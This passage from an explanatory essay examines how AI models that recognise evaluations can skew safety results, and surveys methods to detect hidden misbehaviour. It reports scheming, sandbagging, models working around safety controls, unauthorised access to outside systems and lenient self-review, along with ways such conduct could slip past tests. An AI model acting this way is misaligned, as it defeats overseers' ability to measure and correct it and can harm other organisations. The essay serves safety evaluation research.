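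A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions. It contrasts this with a 2026 finding from Google DeepMind that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capture-the-flag contest. An obvious test may therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

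*What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?* reports a small test in which Opus 4.7 hedged its answers about equally often whether or not the prompts mentioned evaluation. This only weakly supports the claim that awareness of being tested has little effect, because hedging is almost no evidence of how dangerous a model is.

The effect may also grow. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a short training run in which awareness rose even though the team had removed examples that mentioned evaluation. He expects the same at any company that trains modern models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Results from last year's models are therefore a poor basis for assuming that $w$ is small.

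### Evidence with other sources of error

Internal measurements can help because a model may behave well while its internal activity shows that it has recognised a test. But evaluators usually take these measurements during tests, so they may miss a tendency that is active only in real use. Kovařík and colleagues warn that advanced models might make the measurements less informative, though they think this could be harder than defeating an ordinary benchmark. When a language model interprets or scores the measurements, its mistakes may also match those of the models that grade behavioural tests.

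Evaluators who study records of real use don't have to make a test convincing. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. When it earlier monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found no sandbagging, but it did find rare cases of the model working around safety controls to finish a user's task.

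A company can easily miss such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, but found no other cases as severe.

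Those incidents also show that a model's belief that it is being tested doesn't guarantee safety, because a model that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation can do real damage.

Records of real use and automated audits share a source of error when similar models review both. Mythos 5.1 rated bad behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when Anthropic told it that another instance of Claude was responsible. That bias is small, but a reviewer that failed to recognise a certain kind of harm would miss it in both places. Records also become available only after people have started using the model, and they provide little evidence about dangers that it has not yet had an opportunity to show.

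More realistic scenarios reduce the chance that a model recognises a test. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind project, places honeypots in four codebases in real use. Researchers gave the models conflicting goals, some as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils, and found that having a conflicting goal strongly predicted scheming. Recognising the test usually suppressed scheming, but some models schemed anyway. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the results don't show how often models develop such goals on their own.

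Realistic scenarios are still behavioural tests, so a model that recognises all of them as tests will pass them. They can be as valuable as internal measurements if enough of the hiding models fail to recognise them. In the earlier example, reducing the share of models that hide from 20% to 10% would lower the probability of ten passes from 0.20 to 0.10, the same improvement that the internal test provides.

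Another approach is to show that a model lacks the abilities it would need in order to hide. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, also from Google DeepMind, argues that a model that fails its tests of those abilities very likely can't scheme successfully in real use. This argument is becoming harder to make. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert side tasks, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

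A model could also deliberately fail a test of ability. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Evaluators can use statistical checks to look for such underperformance without access to a model's internal states.

One check, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried, searches for improbable answer patterns. It worked much less well when a model was cautious about everything. A second check compares a model's estimated ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate for the same model. It can detect a change that affects every item, but it cannot be used on a new model, which has no earlier estimate.

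These checks use the same questions and graders as the benchmarks, so they share any scoring errors. They also depend on the reference models having answered normally. If many of those models had underperformed similarly, a new model that did the same would look ordinary.

An evaluator needs to know what share of hiding models each of these methods would expose. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a test of whether the company's audits could catch models trained to sabotage it overtly. That is a useful positive control, but models trained to hide would give a better estimate of this share. If a laboratory built 20 such models and an internal test exposed 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so the 0.10 in the earlier example could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.15.
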